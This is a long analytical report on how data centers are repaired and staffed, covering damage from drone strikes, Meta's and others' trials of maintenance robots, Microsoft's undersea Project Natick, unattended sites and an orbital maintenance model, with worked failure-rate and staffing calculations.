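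The drones damaged the buildings and cut off power, and in some places water from the fire suppression systems damaged more equipment, according to an AWS statement in The National (2026). ThaiCERT's *Drone Attacks on AWS Data Centers in the Middle East* (2026) reports that AWS began repairing the sites and recovering its software at the same time, giving priority to core services. AWS also advised customers to restore their backups in other regions, ideally in Europe, according to 404 Media.

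AWS has published little about the work inside the buildings, but each type of damage needs a different crew. Structural engineers have to decide whether a hall is safe to enter. Electricians then have to test and reconnect the power supply, and technicians have to dry, test or discard every wet server. This work is unlike routinely replacing one failed part, and much of it would be beyond a robot trained to work in an orderly aisle.

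Six months later, the repairs were still unfinished. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE availability zones, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). An availability zone is one or more data centers that are supposed to fail independently of other zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline too. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, and AWS was replacing the damaged infrastructure.

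Storing copies of data in several zones normally protects customers if one building is lost. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to AWS, the damage extended over multiple zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand. Drones struck AWS's Bahrain sites again in April, so crews faced new damage and the danger of further attacks.

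The Russian technology company Yandex had a similar problem on October 8, when a reported Ukrainian drone strike shut down its data center in Sasovo and the company moved work to its other sites, according to *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex warned customers that they might be limited in creating new cloud resources and advised them to move their work elsewhere. Another strike within two days knocked out parts of a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, and DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports an attack on a third site, in Vladimir. Yandex has five data centers in Russia, so work moved from a damaged site could end up at one that is attacked later.

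## Robots on trial in server halls

Unlike patrol robots, which mostly move around and look, repair robots have to touch running equipment without disturbing whatever is next to it. Several companies are testing whether robots can do this in working data centers. The most detailed account is WIRED's *Inside Meta's Push to Put Robots to Work in Data Centers* (August 2026), which draws on interviews with current and former workers. Meta declined to comment on the specific trials, according to the technology news site tbreak, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from those workers.

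Business of Business, which tracked Meta's job listings, found that the company had been looking for data center robotics engineers since at least May 2019, when it was still called Facebook. Eric Xu, a senior robotics manager at Meta, said at a conference in 2025 that the long-term goals included using robots to respond to incidents, monitor conditions in the halls and do preventive maintenance.

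### Meta's machines

| Machine | Task | Status | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugger | Moves heavy racks | In use at several sites, including in Iowa and Virginia | Disconnect and reconnect the rack |
| Inventory robot | Tracks parts, looks for failed equipment | In use for parts, on trial for inspection | Open doors, steer it between buildings, check colored lights |
| Button presser | Presses the power button on a Mac Mini or similar machine | In use | Send the command |
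| Two Watney robots with two arms each | Swap network cables | On trial in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 | Supervise |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | Turns servers off and on | On trial | Supervise |
| ABB arms on wheels | Reseat components | On trial at Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio | Supervise |

All six robots are at about Level 2 on Microsoft's scale of repair automation, where a machine does one specialized task under supervision or remote control. The tugger comes closest to Level 3 because it drives itself, but moving a rack is only one part of installing it.

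The two robots that Meta uses most widely don't repair anything. One is the tugger, a motorized cart that Meta first showed in 2023. TechRadar reported that Jtec builds the carts and that large technology companies want to move racks fully loaded, which staff could not safely do by themselves. Moving a loaded rack saves technicians from emptying it first and refilling it afterward.

The inventory robot moves on wheels, scans barcodes, and plans its own routes. Its camera records only in grayscale, so the robot can't distinguish a red warning light from a green one. A color camera should easily fix this, and most servers report their faults over the network anyway.

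The building causes more trouble, because the robot has difficulty with corners and with cables on the floor. *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026), an account of the program in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, adds that the robots are few and rather slow, and that a person has to open doors and steer them remotely between buildings. Workers have also complained about how long the robots spend recharging. An operator could solve some of these problems with automatic doors and cable covers, but a site with many old buildings would need a lot of them.

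### Cables, power buttons and loose parts

Watney Robotics demonstrated a laundry-folding robot in 2023 and turned to data centers only in early 2025, a few months before the trial in Altoona began. Cloth and cables both bend unpredictably, but mistakes are harder to correct in a data center, where a robot that tugs on the wrong cable may interrupt a training job.

Meta often tests new equipment in Altoona and then moves what works to its other sites. More than a year after the trial began, the two Watney robots still needed supervision and were slower than technicians. Meta had not announced a timetable for using them more widely.

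A robot that is slower than a technician could still be useful, because it can work longer hours and spare servers let most repairs wait. None of the accounts gives the difference in speed, but suppose a robot takes twice as long over each job and spends a third of the day charging. In its 16 working hours, it would do what a technician does in eight, which is more than the six productive hours in a technician's shift. This advantage is lost if somebody has to watch the robot, because each job then takes more human time than doing it by hand.

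The Kinova arm has the simpler task of cutting and restoring a server's power. Software can usually do this remotely. An arm would help when the server's own management chip has stopped responding, or when a machine such as a Mac Mini has no such chip. Even then, an operator could install power strips with remotely controlled outlets, which have no joints to wear out and require no navigation. The arm would be more valuable if it could also do other jobs.

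ABB's machines have four wheels, a lift and an arm with six joints, according to Techstrong IT and ServerNews. The lift should help with racks more than two meters tall, where people struggle. But Prometheus is a hard place to test a mobile robot. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the site as a mix of weatherproof tents, rented colocation space and ordinary data center buildings. A robot that can't get through doors by itself would either stay in one building or need someone to take it to the next.

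Meta has acknowledged internally that robots are not equipped for the intensive cabling that Nvidia's GB300 systems require, TechRepublic reports. This is a serious limitation because these racks are among the newest that Meta would want robots to service. Epoch AI estimates that Prometheus uses Nvidia's B300 chips, from the same generation. The robots there might therefore be able to reseat parts long before they can cable the racks.

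ServerNews reports that earlier robots sometimes damaged servers while attempting very simple tasks, but that robots have since become cheaper and the AI models that control them have improved. Helen Oleynikova, chief executive of Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution," which was a fair description in August. Microsoft's arm reseated a transceiver in 25 of 30 trials. That is better published evidence than exists for any of Meta's repair robots, although the cables in Microsoft's trials were unusually tidy.

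### The 80 percent estimate

One Meta worker told WIRED that a robot able to swap cables successfully could eventually take over up to 80 percent of the workload in some roles. The robots in Altoona don't yet work that well. Techstrong IT and tbreak both point out that the 80 percent figure was a worker's estimate, not a company forecast.

The claim became broader as other outlets repeated it. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports a worker's fear that robots could replace 80 percent of data center technicians. Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* (2026) gives 80 percent as the share of the day that many workers spend troubleshooting and upgrading equipment. Counting the original, these are three different claims. A robot could take over most of the cable work that fills 80 percent of one technician's day without taking any work from a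 colleague who replaces GPUs.

The estimate is plausible for someone who does little except cabling, but few people at a site have such a job. At the 100,000-GPU example site, link repairs take about seven technicians a day if they visit every flapping link, which requires about 12 employees to cover all year. If robots did 80 percent of their work, the site would need about ten fewer people out of 225, or 4 percent of its staff. Installing new racks involves far more cabling, so the reduction in staff could be larger while a site is growing. But Meta considers the cabling in the newest racks too difficult for its robots.

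Supervision would also offset some of the savings. If a technician has to stand beside the robot while it swaps a cable, the technician is not free to do other work.

### More workers or fewer

Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan responded to the reports by citing a shortage of skilled labor during the construction boom. "We need more workers, not fewer," he said. The company has started programs to train thousands of people a year in electrical, mechanical and plumbing work. ServerNews reports that the training is free and that people who complete it are guaranteed jobs in Louisiana, Ohio, Indiana or Texas.

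This doesn't contradict the worker's estimate. Electricians and plumbers build data centers and maintain their power and cooling, and none of Meta's trials involves that work. Server technicians do most of the cable swapping and part reseating. Meta could also hire more technicians overall while employing fewer at each site. Epoch AI projects that the computing power at Prometheus will rise from 471 megawatts in October 2026 to 1,022 in the third quarter of 2028. If robots and better hardware halved the number of workers per megawatt by then, the site would need about 8 percent more people than in October 2026.

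*Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) describes low morale among workers in Altoona. A person familiar with staff group chats said the general feeling was that everyone would be gone in a few years because of the robots.

Another worker feared instead that the jobs would remain but require less skill. This worker said Meta wants "smart hands", people "just capable enough to follow AI instructions and not mess anything up."

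The second fear has more evidence behind it, because Google's software already tells technicians which part to repair in most cases. Such software doesn't require robots and can work at any site with good enough data. The hardest faults still go to expert technicians, but an operator would need fewer of them. Technicians would also become easier to replace with cheaper workers or, eventually, machines.

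### Humanoids in Michigan

Hyperscale Data, which mines cryptocurrency and rents out data center space, has announced the most ambitious plan, to put 143 humanoid robots in its Michigan data center. The Chinese company Agibot supplies the robots and lets Hyperscale Data's robotics subsidiary resell them under its own brand as OPR-R2, according to TechNode Global. humanoid.guide's *Hyperscale Data plans OPR-R2 humanoid robot deployment* gives the price as $13.4 million, or about $94,000 per robot. That is roughly half the lowest price for a Spot patrol robot.

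| Date in 2026 | What the company announced |
|---|---|
| May | Agreement for up to 143 robots |
| June 11 | Production of the first 30 has begun |
| July 17 | Installation in Michigan has begun |
| September 14 | The company will not sell the data center for less than $750 million |

At least some robots seem to have arrived, but it's unclear how many are working or whether any do maintenance. In June, Hyperscale Data gave no delivery date for the other 113. It announced the start of installation in July (Hyperscale Data, 2026) and two months later set its minimum price for selling the whole Michigan site (Hyperscale Data, 2026). A buyer might not want to continue the robot program.

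The plan is mostly about developing robots. Hyperscale Data's *Company Expects to Deploy First 30 OPR-R2 Humanoid Robots* (2026) assigns the first 30 to a laboratory for training AI models, where they will work beside data center employees and help collect data. Their task list includes "facility operations" after data collection, model training and simulation. The company has also set aside about 100,000 of the building's 617,000 square feet for robotics. At the ratio JLARC reported in Virginia, one worker per 5,000 square feet, the whole building would have about 123 employees. A fleet of 143 robots would outnumber them, which makes more sense for a robotics laboratory than for a maintenance crew.

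Collecting such data can take a lot of labor. Robots often learn a task from recordings in which a person controls them, as in the fiber experiment by He and colleagues. If each of the first 30 robots needs its own operator for one shift a day, the laboratory needs 30 people before the robots have replaced anyone. While people controlled them, the robots would be at Level 2 only if they were doing actual repairs.

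Other companies have chosen narrower projects. Google became interested in robots partly because GPU racks are much heavier than traditional ones and create new safety concerns for staff, according to Data Center Frontier's *OCP 2024 Spotlight* (2024). ABB and the start-up Molg plan robotic cells that take apart retired servers and recover the components. Disassembly is easier than repair because the server is already out of the rack and doesn't have to work afterward.

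In September 2025 SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, announced a rack without cables, designed so that robots can install servers, inspect them and replace faulty ones, Robotics & Automation News reported. The design would remove the cables that have hindered nearly every robot in this field. It would not help with the racks that operators already own, and connections between racks would still need fiber.

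Humanoid robots may become common in warehouses before they do in data centers. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, a logistics company, may use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years if trials succeed. In a warehouse, a robot can repeat the same few movements thousands of times a day. Data center repairs are less frequent and more varied, so robots there would get less practice at each kind.

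### What a 96 percent success rate leaves behind

At a 96 percent success rate, robots doing 500 tasks a day would fail 20 times, or once every 72 minutes on average, and somebody would have to deal with each failure. Clearing a failure can take longer than the original task would have, because the technician first has to work out what the robot did.

The table assumes a technician needs 15 minutes to do a task by hand and 30 minutes to clear a failure. Doing all 500 tasks by hand would take 125 hours of labor a day.

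| Success per attempt | Failures per day | Hours of labor to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| 83.3% (Microsoft's transceiver arm) | 83 | 42 |
| 96% | 20 | 10 |
| 99% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only the first rate was measured, on a single task, and the others are examples. At a rate of 96 percent, robots would save 92 percent of the labor if nobody had to watch them.

Supervision can easily cancel this out. If a robot needs 30 minutes per task and a person watches every attempt, the 500 tasks take 250 hours of human time, twice as much as doing them by hand. If one person watches three robots, the total drops to about 93 hours, including the failures. With ten robots per person, it drops to 35 hours. For Meta's trials, the number of robots one person can supervise therefore matters at least as much as the success rate, but Meta has not published either figure.

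Long jobs are harder still because the chances multiply. Replacing a liquid-cooled tray takes about eight steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 96 percent of the time would complete the whole job only

**0.96⁸ ≈ 72 percent**

of the time. To complete 96 percent of the jobs, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.5 percent of the time. Replacing a switch with 96 transceivers is worse. Even at 99 percent per transceiver, the robot would get through all of them without a mistake in only 38 percent of attempts.

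A robot can sometimes retry a failed task, but the cause of the failure is usually still there. Microsoft's arm failed mostly where ties bundle the cables tightly, and repeating the same movement wouldn't loosen them. Retrying therefore can't be expected to cut the failures in 500 tasks from 20 to 0.8, as it would if a second attempt had the same chance of success as the first. A robot that recognizes a tight bundle and leaves it alone is safer than one that keeps trying.

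A robot that fails by giving up and calling a technician only delays the repair, but one that pulls out a healthy cable creates a new repair and may stop a training job. If one in 20 failures were of the second kind, the robots in the example would cause one new fault a day.

Few sites have 500 repairs a day. The 100,000-GPU site has about 21 in the middle case, 14 on servers and seven on links. At that rate, a site would need roughly 2.4 million GPUs to reach 500. A smaller site could reach 500 if its robots also handled flapping links, deliveries and installation. With 21 repairs a day, robots that succeeded 96 percent of the time would leave about six failures a week. One technician could clear them in a few hours, and most could wait until the next working day. The operator would still need a technician with the skills to finish whatever the robots couldn't.

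A robot would reach Level 3 if it could complete whole repairs like this with limited supervision. None of the machines on trial at Meta has done so, as far as the published accounts show.

### Repairing the robots

Robots add to the equipment that people have to maintain. Their batteries age, their grippers wear, their cameras get dirty or lose alignment, and their joints eventually need new motors or gears. Asylon's patrol robots have needed repairs, although their work is much simpler. A robot that breaks down in an aisle may also block the way to the racks until somebody moves it.

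The reports on Meta's trials don't identify who repairs the robots. The likely candidates are Meta's own robotics engineers and technicians from the manufacturers. GXO plans to use its humanoids under a robotics-as-a-service contract, in which the customer pays to use the robots and the supplier usually maintains them. People would still do the repairs, but the supplier would employ them. Hyperscale Data's subsidiary expected to assemble its own robots from delivered components, so it will presumably need people who can take them apart for repairs.

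Maintaining the robots should take a modest amount of work. The 21 daily repairs at the 100,000-GPU site take two hours each, or 42 technician-hours in total. If each robot did eight technician-hours of work a day, six would be enough, provided every robot could do every repair and reach every hall. Doubling the fleet to 12 would allow for breakdowns and for robots that can't leave their building. If each robot needed two hours of maintenance a week, the total would be about 1,250 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee, compared with more than 15,000 hours to do the repairs by hand.

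That employee would be hard to replace with another robot. Robots can already drive themselves to a charger, and some can change their own batteries, but replacing a worn joint means opening the machine, handling small screws and wires, and calibrating the arm afterward. Robot makers could help by building limbs that detach as single modules, which another robot could swap and send away for repair. People would then do the repairs at a repair center instead of in the data hall.

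## Data centers that run with nobody on site

Operators can run a data center without resident staff even before robots are good enough to maintain it, either by leaving broken hardware in place or by sending a crew only occasionally. Microsoft tried the first approach under the sea, and other companies have used the second on land. In a recent study of data centers in orbit, robots would do nearly all the maintenance.

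### Microsoft's undersea module

On June 1, 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed 36 meters down off Orkney, Scotland. Nobody opened it for more than two years. The project had kept a smaller vessel underwater in the Pacific for 105 days in 2015, according to Microsoft.

The cylinder was about the size of a shipping container and held 12 racks, which together drew 240 kilowatts, according to Microsoft's *Project Natick*. It contained dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure instead of air and ran on electricity from the Orkney grid. Microsoft designed it to run for up to five years without maintenance. If a server failed, the team would take it offline and leave it in place until the cylinder was raised.

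People did plenty of physical work before and after the cylinder's time underwater. The French shipbuilder Naval Group built it, and a marine contractor working from a barge lowered it and later raised it with winches and robots. Each operation took a full day and needed unusually calm seas. Workers then washed off the barnacles, trucked the cylinder to a yard, unbolted one end and slid out the racks.

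DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports the results alongside those of a comparison group that Microsoft kept in an ordinary data center.

| | Under the sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures in 25 months | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Failures per year | 0.3% | 2.8% |

Other reports give different counts. Microsoft says the cylinder had 864 servers, and the BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years* reports that eight of 855 failed. Microsoft announced that the undersea failure rate was one-eighth of the rate on land. Six failures would give about that ratio, while eight would give about one-sixth. The BBC may therefore have confused the undersea failures with the eight on land.

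The difference is too large to be a coincidence, but 14 failures are too few to measure it precisely. Servers on land could plausibly have failed anywhere from 2.6 to 30 times as often.

It's also unclear what made the difference. Microsoft's researchers thought the main reasons were the nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and the absence of people bumping into components. DCD reports that the company also cited the steady temperature outside. The experiment changed all of these at once, so separating them would have required more groups, such as servers in nitrogen that technicians regularly handled and servers in ordinary air that nobody touched. The answer matters on land because a hall full of nitrogen would be dangerous to enter without breathing equipment, and every repair would take longer.

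The results are weak evidence about GPUs because Natick used standard servers with FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Each server drew about 280 watts. At the 1.5 kilowatts per GPU assumed for the 100,000-GPU example site, an eight-GPU server and its share of the building's equipment draw about 12 kilowatts, so Natick's power supply could have run only 20 of them.

At that size, the 150-megawatt example site would need 625 cylinders. If a single barge lowered and raised each one once every five years, it would need 1,250 days of calm seas, more than two-thirds of the days in that period. Bigger or denser cylinders would need fewer trips, but each would put more hardware out of reach.

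### Why Microsoft stopped

Noelle Walsh, who runs Microsoft's cloud operations, told DCD in 2024, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She said that Natick had worked and that the company would apply the lessons elsewhere, but that it was now more selective about its experiments. In a separate statement, Microsoft said it would keep Natick as a research platform for ideas such as immersing servers in liquid.

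Neither statement mentions cost. Ben Cutler, who led the project, said in 2020 that the servers' failure rate was considerably lower than his economic model required for Natick to match a data center on land, so reliability doesn't seem to have been the obstacle.

A more likely one is that nobody can change anything inside a sealed cylinder. An AI company may want to replace its GPUs after three years because better ones exist, or fix a faulty batch of power supplies in the first month. Technicians can do this rack by rack on land, but the operator of an undersea cylinder has to hire a barge and shut down every server inside.

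DCD also asked Walsh whether Natick could lead to data centers run by robots without people. She replied that Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because some new servers would be very heavy, and that the company knew it needed people.

The Chinese company Highlander has taken the idea further commercially. It deployed a 1,433-ton underwater data center off the island of Hainan in 2023, according to DCD. Such a site could provide much better evidence than Natick if its operator counted failures over several years, ran matching servers on land, and recorded how often crews had to raise the equipment.

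### Visiting crews on land

AOL, the internet company, opened a small data center without resident staff in 2011, and EdgeConneX later built a business on such sites. Both relied on visiting crews instead. This makes sense for small sites because even a minimum resident crew is large relative to the amount of equipment. EdgeConneX said a two-megawatt site couldn't afford 22 people, which would be 11 per megawatt, compared with about 1.5 at Fairwater.

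The economic objection to unattended sites is that broken servers sit idle until the next visit. The table below compares monthly visits with a resident crew that repairs each server within three days. The figures are based on 2 percent of servers failing each month and on a server price of $300,000 and a life of five years, so each year that a server sits idle wastes $60,000.

| | 2 MW site | 150 MW site |
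|---|---|---|
| Servers | 167 | 12,500 |
| Failures per month | 3 | 250 |
| Average number idle with monthly visits | 1.7 | 125 |
| Average number idle with a resident crew | 0.3 | 25 |
| Yearly saving from faster repair | $80,000 | $6 million |

At the small site, the saving wouldn't pay for even one employee at $100,000 a year. At the large site, it would pay for 60, while the 3,000 repairs a year, at two hours each, would keep only about five busy. An operator with a large AI site would therefore lose money by running it without technicians on site.

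A leak or fire at an unattended site can spread before anyone arrives, which is one reason Uptime recommends a minimum crew. Supporters of unattended sites can reply that an empty building has nobody to injure and that people also cause accidents. Natick's results are consistent with this reply but don't prove it.

Whether a data center can run with nobody on site depends largely on how long it can stay down, since somebody usually has to repair it before it can restart. If a small site's customers also have copies of their data and programs elsewhere, the operator can wait a few hours for a crew. A one-gigawatt campus has about 667,000 GPUs at 1.5 kilowatts each. If each GPU earns $2 an hour, every hour the campus is down waiting for a crew costs about $1.3 million in revenue.

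### If nobody repairs the servers

Suppose an AI data center copied Natick completely and left every failed server in place. The share still working would be

**(1 − monthly failure rate)^months**

At 2 percent a month, 78 percent of servers would still work after a year, and at 5 percent, 54 percent would.

| Time without repairs | Natick's rate (0.03% a month) | 2% a month | 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
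| 6 months | 99.8% | 89% | 74% |
| 1 year | 99.7% | 78% | 54% |
| 2 years | 99.3% | 62% | 29% |
| 3 years | 99.0% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 years | 98.3% | 30% | 5% |

The higher rates come from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), which reports that about 2 percent of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month on average over two years, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case. The 5 percent column assumes that the worst case continues every month, which is much too pessimistic for Vela.

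IBM counts only crashes that it classified as clear hardware failures. The most common cause was the board that holds the GPUs, followed by the connections between GPUs. The vendor usually handled these failures. IBM's own staff could replace failed memory modules, so servers with that problem returned to service sooner.

The crash rate may overstate how many servers would be lost for good, because one bad server can crash several times. It may also understate the number, because it leaves out faults that don't crash the server, such as a dead GPU or a failed network port. In one case, a fault in a single server's power supply system cut its GPUs from 400 watts to about 150, and a training job on 96 servers ran almost three times slower. Software can remove such a server from the job, but with nobody on site to repair it, that server would be lost too.

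Meta's data suggest a similar range. Its 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If half of those needed hands-on repair, 3.5 percent of servers would drop out each month, and about 65 percent would be left after a year.

Extra servers can make up for the losses, but the number needed rises quickly. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its nodes as a buffer and refills it with repaired or new ones. Without refills, the buffer would last about five months if 2 percent of nodes were lost each month, or two months if 5 percent were. To have 12,500 working servers after a year, an operator would have to start with about 15,900 at the 2 percent rate or 23,100 at the 5 percent rate. At $300,000 each, even the roughly 3,400 extra servers needed at the lower rate would cost about $1 billion, far more than a repair crew would.

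Not all faults are permanent, however. The most frequent problem at Vela was a slow connection inside a server, and resetting the connection worked at least 95 percent of the time. Software can do the reset with nobody on site.

A site whose failed chips are never replaced would also be more useful for running models than for training the largest ones. *ReviveMoE* describes software at the Chinese company Huawei that keeps a model running after a chip fails, even if that chip never works again. On a system with 80 chips, the software resumed service in 10.2 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a full restart. If other chips hold copies of the lost part of the model, they take over. Otherwise, the software can reload that part or, in large deployments, leave it out with little loss of accuracy. An operator could therefore keep the site running as chips failed, though it would serve fewer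 users over time.

### Why a shared fault may come first

Huawei's software handles isolated chip failures, not the loss of several servers at once. The calculation above also assumes that servers fail one by one while power and cooling keep working. At a site without repairs, a fault in shared equipment could end operation while most servers were still working.

A server that has a 2 percent chance of failing each month fails on average about once every four years. If a data hall also has a power or cooling fault that needs hands-on repair once every four years, the hall has the same 2 percent chance of stopping each month. It then has an even chance of stopping within 34 months, when half the servers would still be working. If such faults happen once a year, the hall has an even chance of stopping within about eight months, when 84 percent of its servers would still be working.

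One such fault every four years is not a high rate for a hall full of pumps, valves, breakers and controllers. Without maintenance, these faults would become more likely as strainers clog and batteries age.

Backup equipment is much more effective when a technician can repair one failure before the next. Without repairs, it only delays the problem. If nobody fixes the first pump that fails, the next failure stops the flow.

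An operator can also divide a site into many small sections, each with its own power and cooling, so that a fault stops only one section. Each cylinder in an undersea data center could be such a section. Natick's single module kept working for two years, but one module is too few to estimate how often cooling or power would fail across hundreds.

### A maintenance budget for orbit

A data center in orbit can't rely on visits from technicians. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates how much maintenance such a site would need and assigns all the routine physical work to robots. His example supplies one megawatt to computers in ten 100-kilowatt spacecraft, with an eleventh in reserve. The ten spacecraft hold 200 replaceable compute cartridges of five kilowatts each.

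A robot replacing a cartridge follows much the same order of steps as a technician replacing a server tray. Software first moves the work elsewhere, then cuts the power and coolant. The robot grips the cartridge before unlatching it, pulls it out, inspects the empty bay and inserts a new one. The new cartridge has to pass tests for leaks and electrical faults and run a trial workload before it goes into service.

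The table gives the number of operations per megawatt each year.

| Equipment | After failures | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cartridges | 24 | 50 |
| Storage modules | 21 | 140 |
| Transceivers and network switches | 13 | 70–75 |
| Power converters and distribution | 4 | 20 |
| Batteries | 1 | 3–4 |
| Pumps, valves and thermal controllers | 3 | 30–35 |
| Other equipment, including the robots | 4 | 10–25 |
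| **Total** | **70** | **323–349** |

The total is 393 to 419 operations, and more than four-fifths of them are planned upgrades. In the model, for instance, compute cartridges are replaced with better ones after four years. The work takes 560 to 700 robot-hours a year, including inspections and moving parts. One robot can work about 3,500 hours a year, so a megawatt needs only a fifth of a robot on average. Turyshev still recommends three or four, so that if one breaks down, the others can keep working and help recover it.

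The failure rates are design assumptions, not measurements from orbit. The compute failure rate seems reasonable compared with IBM's experience on the ground. One megawatt would power about 83 eight-GPU servers at 12 kilowatts each. At IBM's rate of 2 percent a month, they would have about 20 failures a year, close to the model's 24.

Turyshev's figures for robot reliability are also requirements, not predictions. At most one operation in 1,000 may need outside recovery, and the goal is one in 10,000. A failed first attempt doesn't count if the robot succeeds after trying again or changing tools, or if another robot finishes the job. Microsoft's transceiver arm, which succeeds in 83 percent of attempts at one simple task, is far from this standard.

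Even proving that a robot is reliable enough to work with nobody on site would take a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that its rate of unrecovered failures is below one in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a single such failure, and about 30,000 to show that it is below one in 10,000. Trials under ideal conditions would also miss rare faults that disable several robots at once, such as a bad software update.

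Turyshev allows the site to lose 0.05 percent of its computing capacity a year. The largest item in this budget, at almost half, covers a safety margin and faults that affect several parts at once. Routine hardware replacement accounts for only 4 percent. Faster robots would therefore do little for availability, but isolating each spacecraft's power and cooling could improve it a lot.

That isolation has to be automatic, as on the ground, because a cartridge that loses its coolant uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute.

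### Scaling the model to Prometheus

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had 471 megawatts available for its computers in late August. At 400 operations per megawatt a year, the rate in Turyshev's model, the site would need 188,400 operations a year, or 516 a day. About 90 a day would follow failures, and most of the rest would be planned refresh. Epoch AI expected the site to reach 676 megawatts by the end of November, which would raise the total to 741 operations a day.

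The 471-megawatt site would need 264,000 to 330,000 robot-hours a year, the full working time of 75 to 94 robots. Turyshev advises keeping robots busy no more than 60 to 70 percent of the time so that urgent jobs don't have to wait. At that rate, the site would need 108 to 157 robots, plus specialized machines and reserves.

| Share of operations that need outside recovery | Cases per year at 471 MW | One case every |
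|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,884 | 4.6 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 188 | 1.9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 19 days |

Even if only one robot job in 1,000 needed human help, somebody would have to rescue a robot or finish its job 188 times a year, or about every other day. At 12 hours of labor per case, Turyshev's middle estimate, that would take about 2,260 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time employees.

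But the model also includes planned human work, such as major upgrades, at 30 hours per megawatt a year. At Prometheus, this comes to about 14,100 hours a year, six times as much as the rescues. The planned work and rescues together would take about 13 employees, each working 1,300 productive hours a year. At Fairwater's staffing ratio, a site this size would have about 700 people, although that figure includes guards and other jobs outside the model.

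These numbers are only an illustration, because several of the model's assumptions don't apply on the ground.

| In the orbital model | At a site like Prometheus |
|---|---|
| Engineers design every connector and bay for robots | Racks assume human hands and loose cables |
| A cartridge weighs about 25 kg and floats | A server can weigh 100 kg and needs a lift |
| Robots refresh one cartridge at a time to save launch weight | Crews can replace whole racks |
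| Spare parts take six months to arrive | Trucks can deliver many parts within days |
| Solar panels and radiators need service | Chillers, generators and switchgear need service |
| Radiation and launch vibration damage hardware | Dust, humidity and technicians damage hardware |
| A resident crew costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year | A technician commutes by car |

Designing the hardware for robots matters most. Turyshev argues that an ordinary rack is unsuitable for orbit because it depends on gravity, air cooling and people routing cables by hand. His robots mostly move standard cartridges in and out of bays with a clear path, so they are more like those in a tape library than the machines Meta is testing. Putting the same robots into Prometheus would not give the same failure rate. An operator would first have to replace the racks with ones built for robots, and the model doesn't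 include that cost.

If crews replaced equipment a rack at a time, the roughly 425 planned operations a day could also fall to a small fraction of that, but each would involve a heavy rack and many cables.

### When people become worthwhile

In the model, human crews are the better option even in orbit once a site is large enough, because the number of problems that robots can't solve grows with the site, while the cost of a habitat and transport for a small crew is largely fixed.

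| Human support in orbit | Size at which it may be worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Single visits to fix a serious fault | Tens of megawatts |
| Work campaigns of 30 to 90 days | Tens to hundreds of megawatts |
| Resident crew | Several hundred megawatts to a gigawatt |

A single visit by people can pay for itself. If it costs $200 million and a megawatt of computing is worth $100 million a year, the visit would cover its cost by restoring eight megawatts three months sooner than robots could.

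A resident crew has to meet two conditions. It needs enough work, which Turyshev estimates would happen somewhere between 67 and 440 megawatts for four to six people. It must also be worth its cost. In his main example, the crew costs $800 million a year and raises the site's availability by one percentage point. This is worth $1 million per megawatt, and other savings add $0.5 million, so the break-even size is

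**800 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 533 megawatts**

With other plausible costs and benefits, the minimum size at which an orbital data center would justify a resident crew ranges from 100 megawatts to five gigawatts. If Prometheus were in orbit, its 471 megawatts would make it slightly too small for a resident crew in the main example.

On the ground, the same formula gives a far smaller break-even size. The ten employees needed for two round-the-clock operator posts cost $1 million a year at $100,000 each. A megawatt of GPUs earns about $11.7 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour, so one percentage point of availability is worth $117,000. If the crew raised availability by one point, it would pay for itself at about nine megawatts, even without other savings.

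On the ground, having operators on site probably saves less than one percentage point of downtime, because an on-call technician can arrive within hours instead of months. If it saves only a tenth as much, or about nine hours a year, the break-even size rises to 86 megawatts. EdgeConneX's two-megawatt sites are well below both break-even sizes, and Prometheus is well above them.
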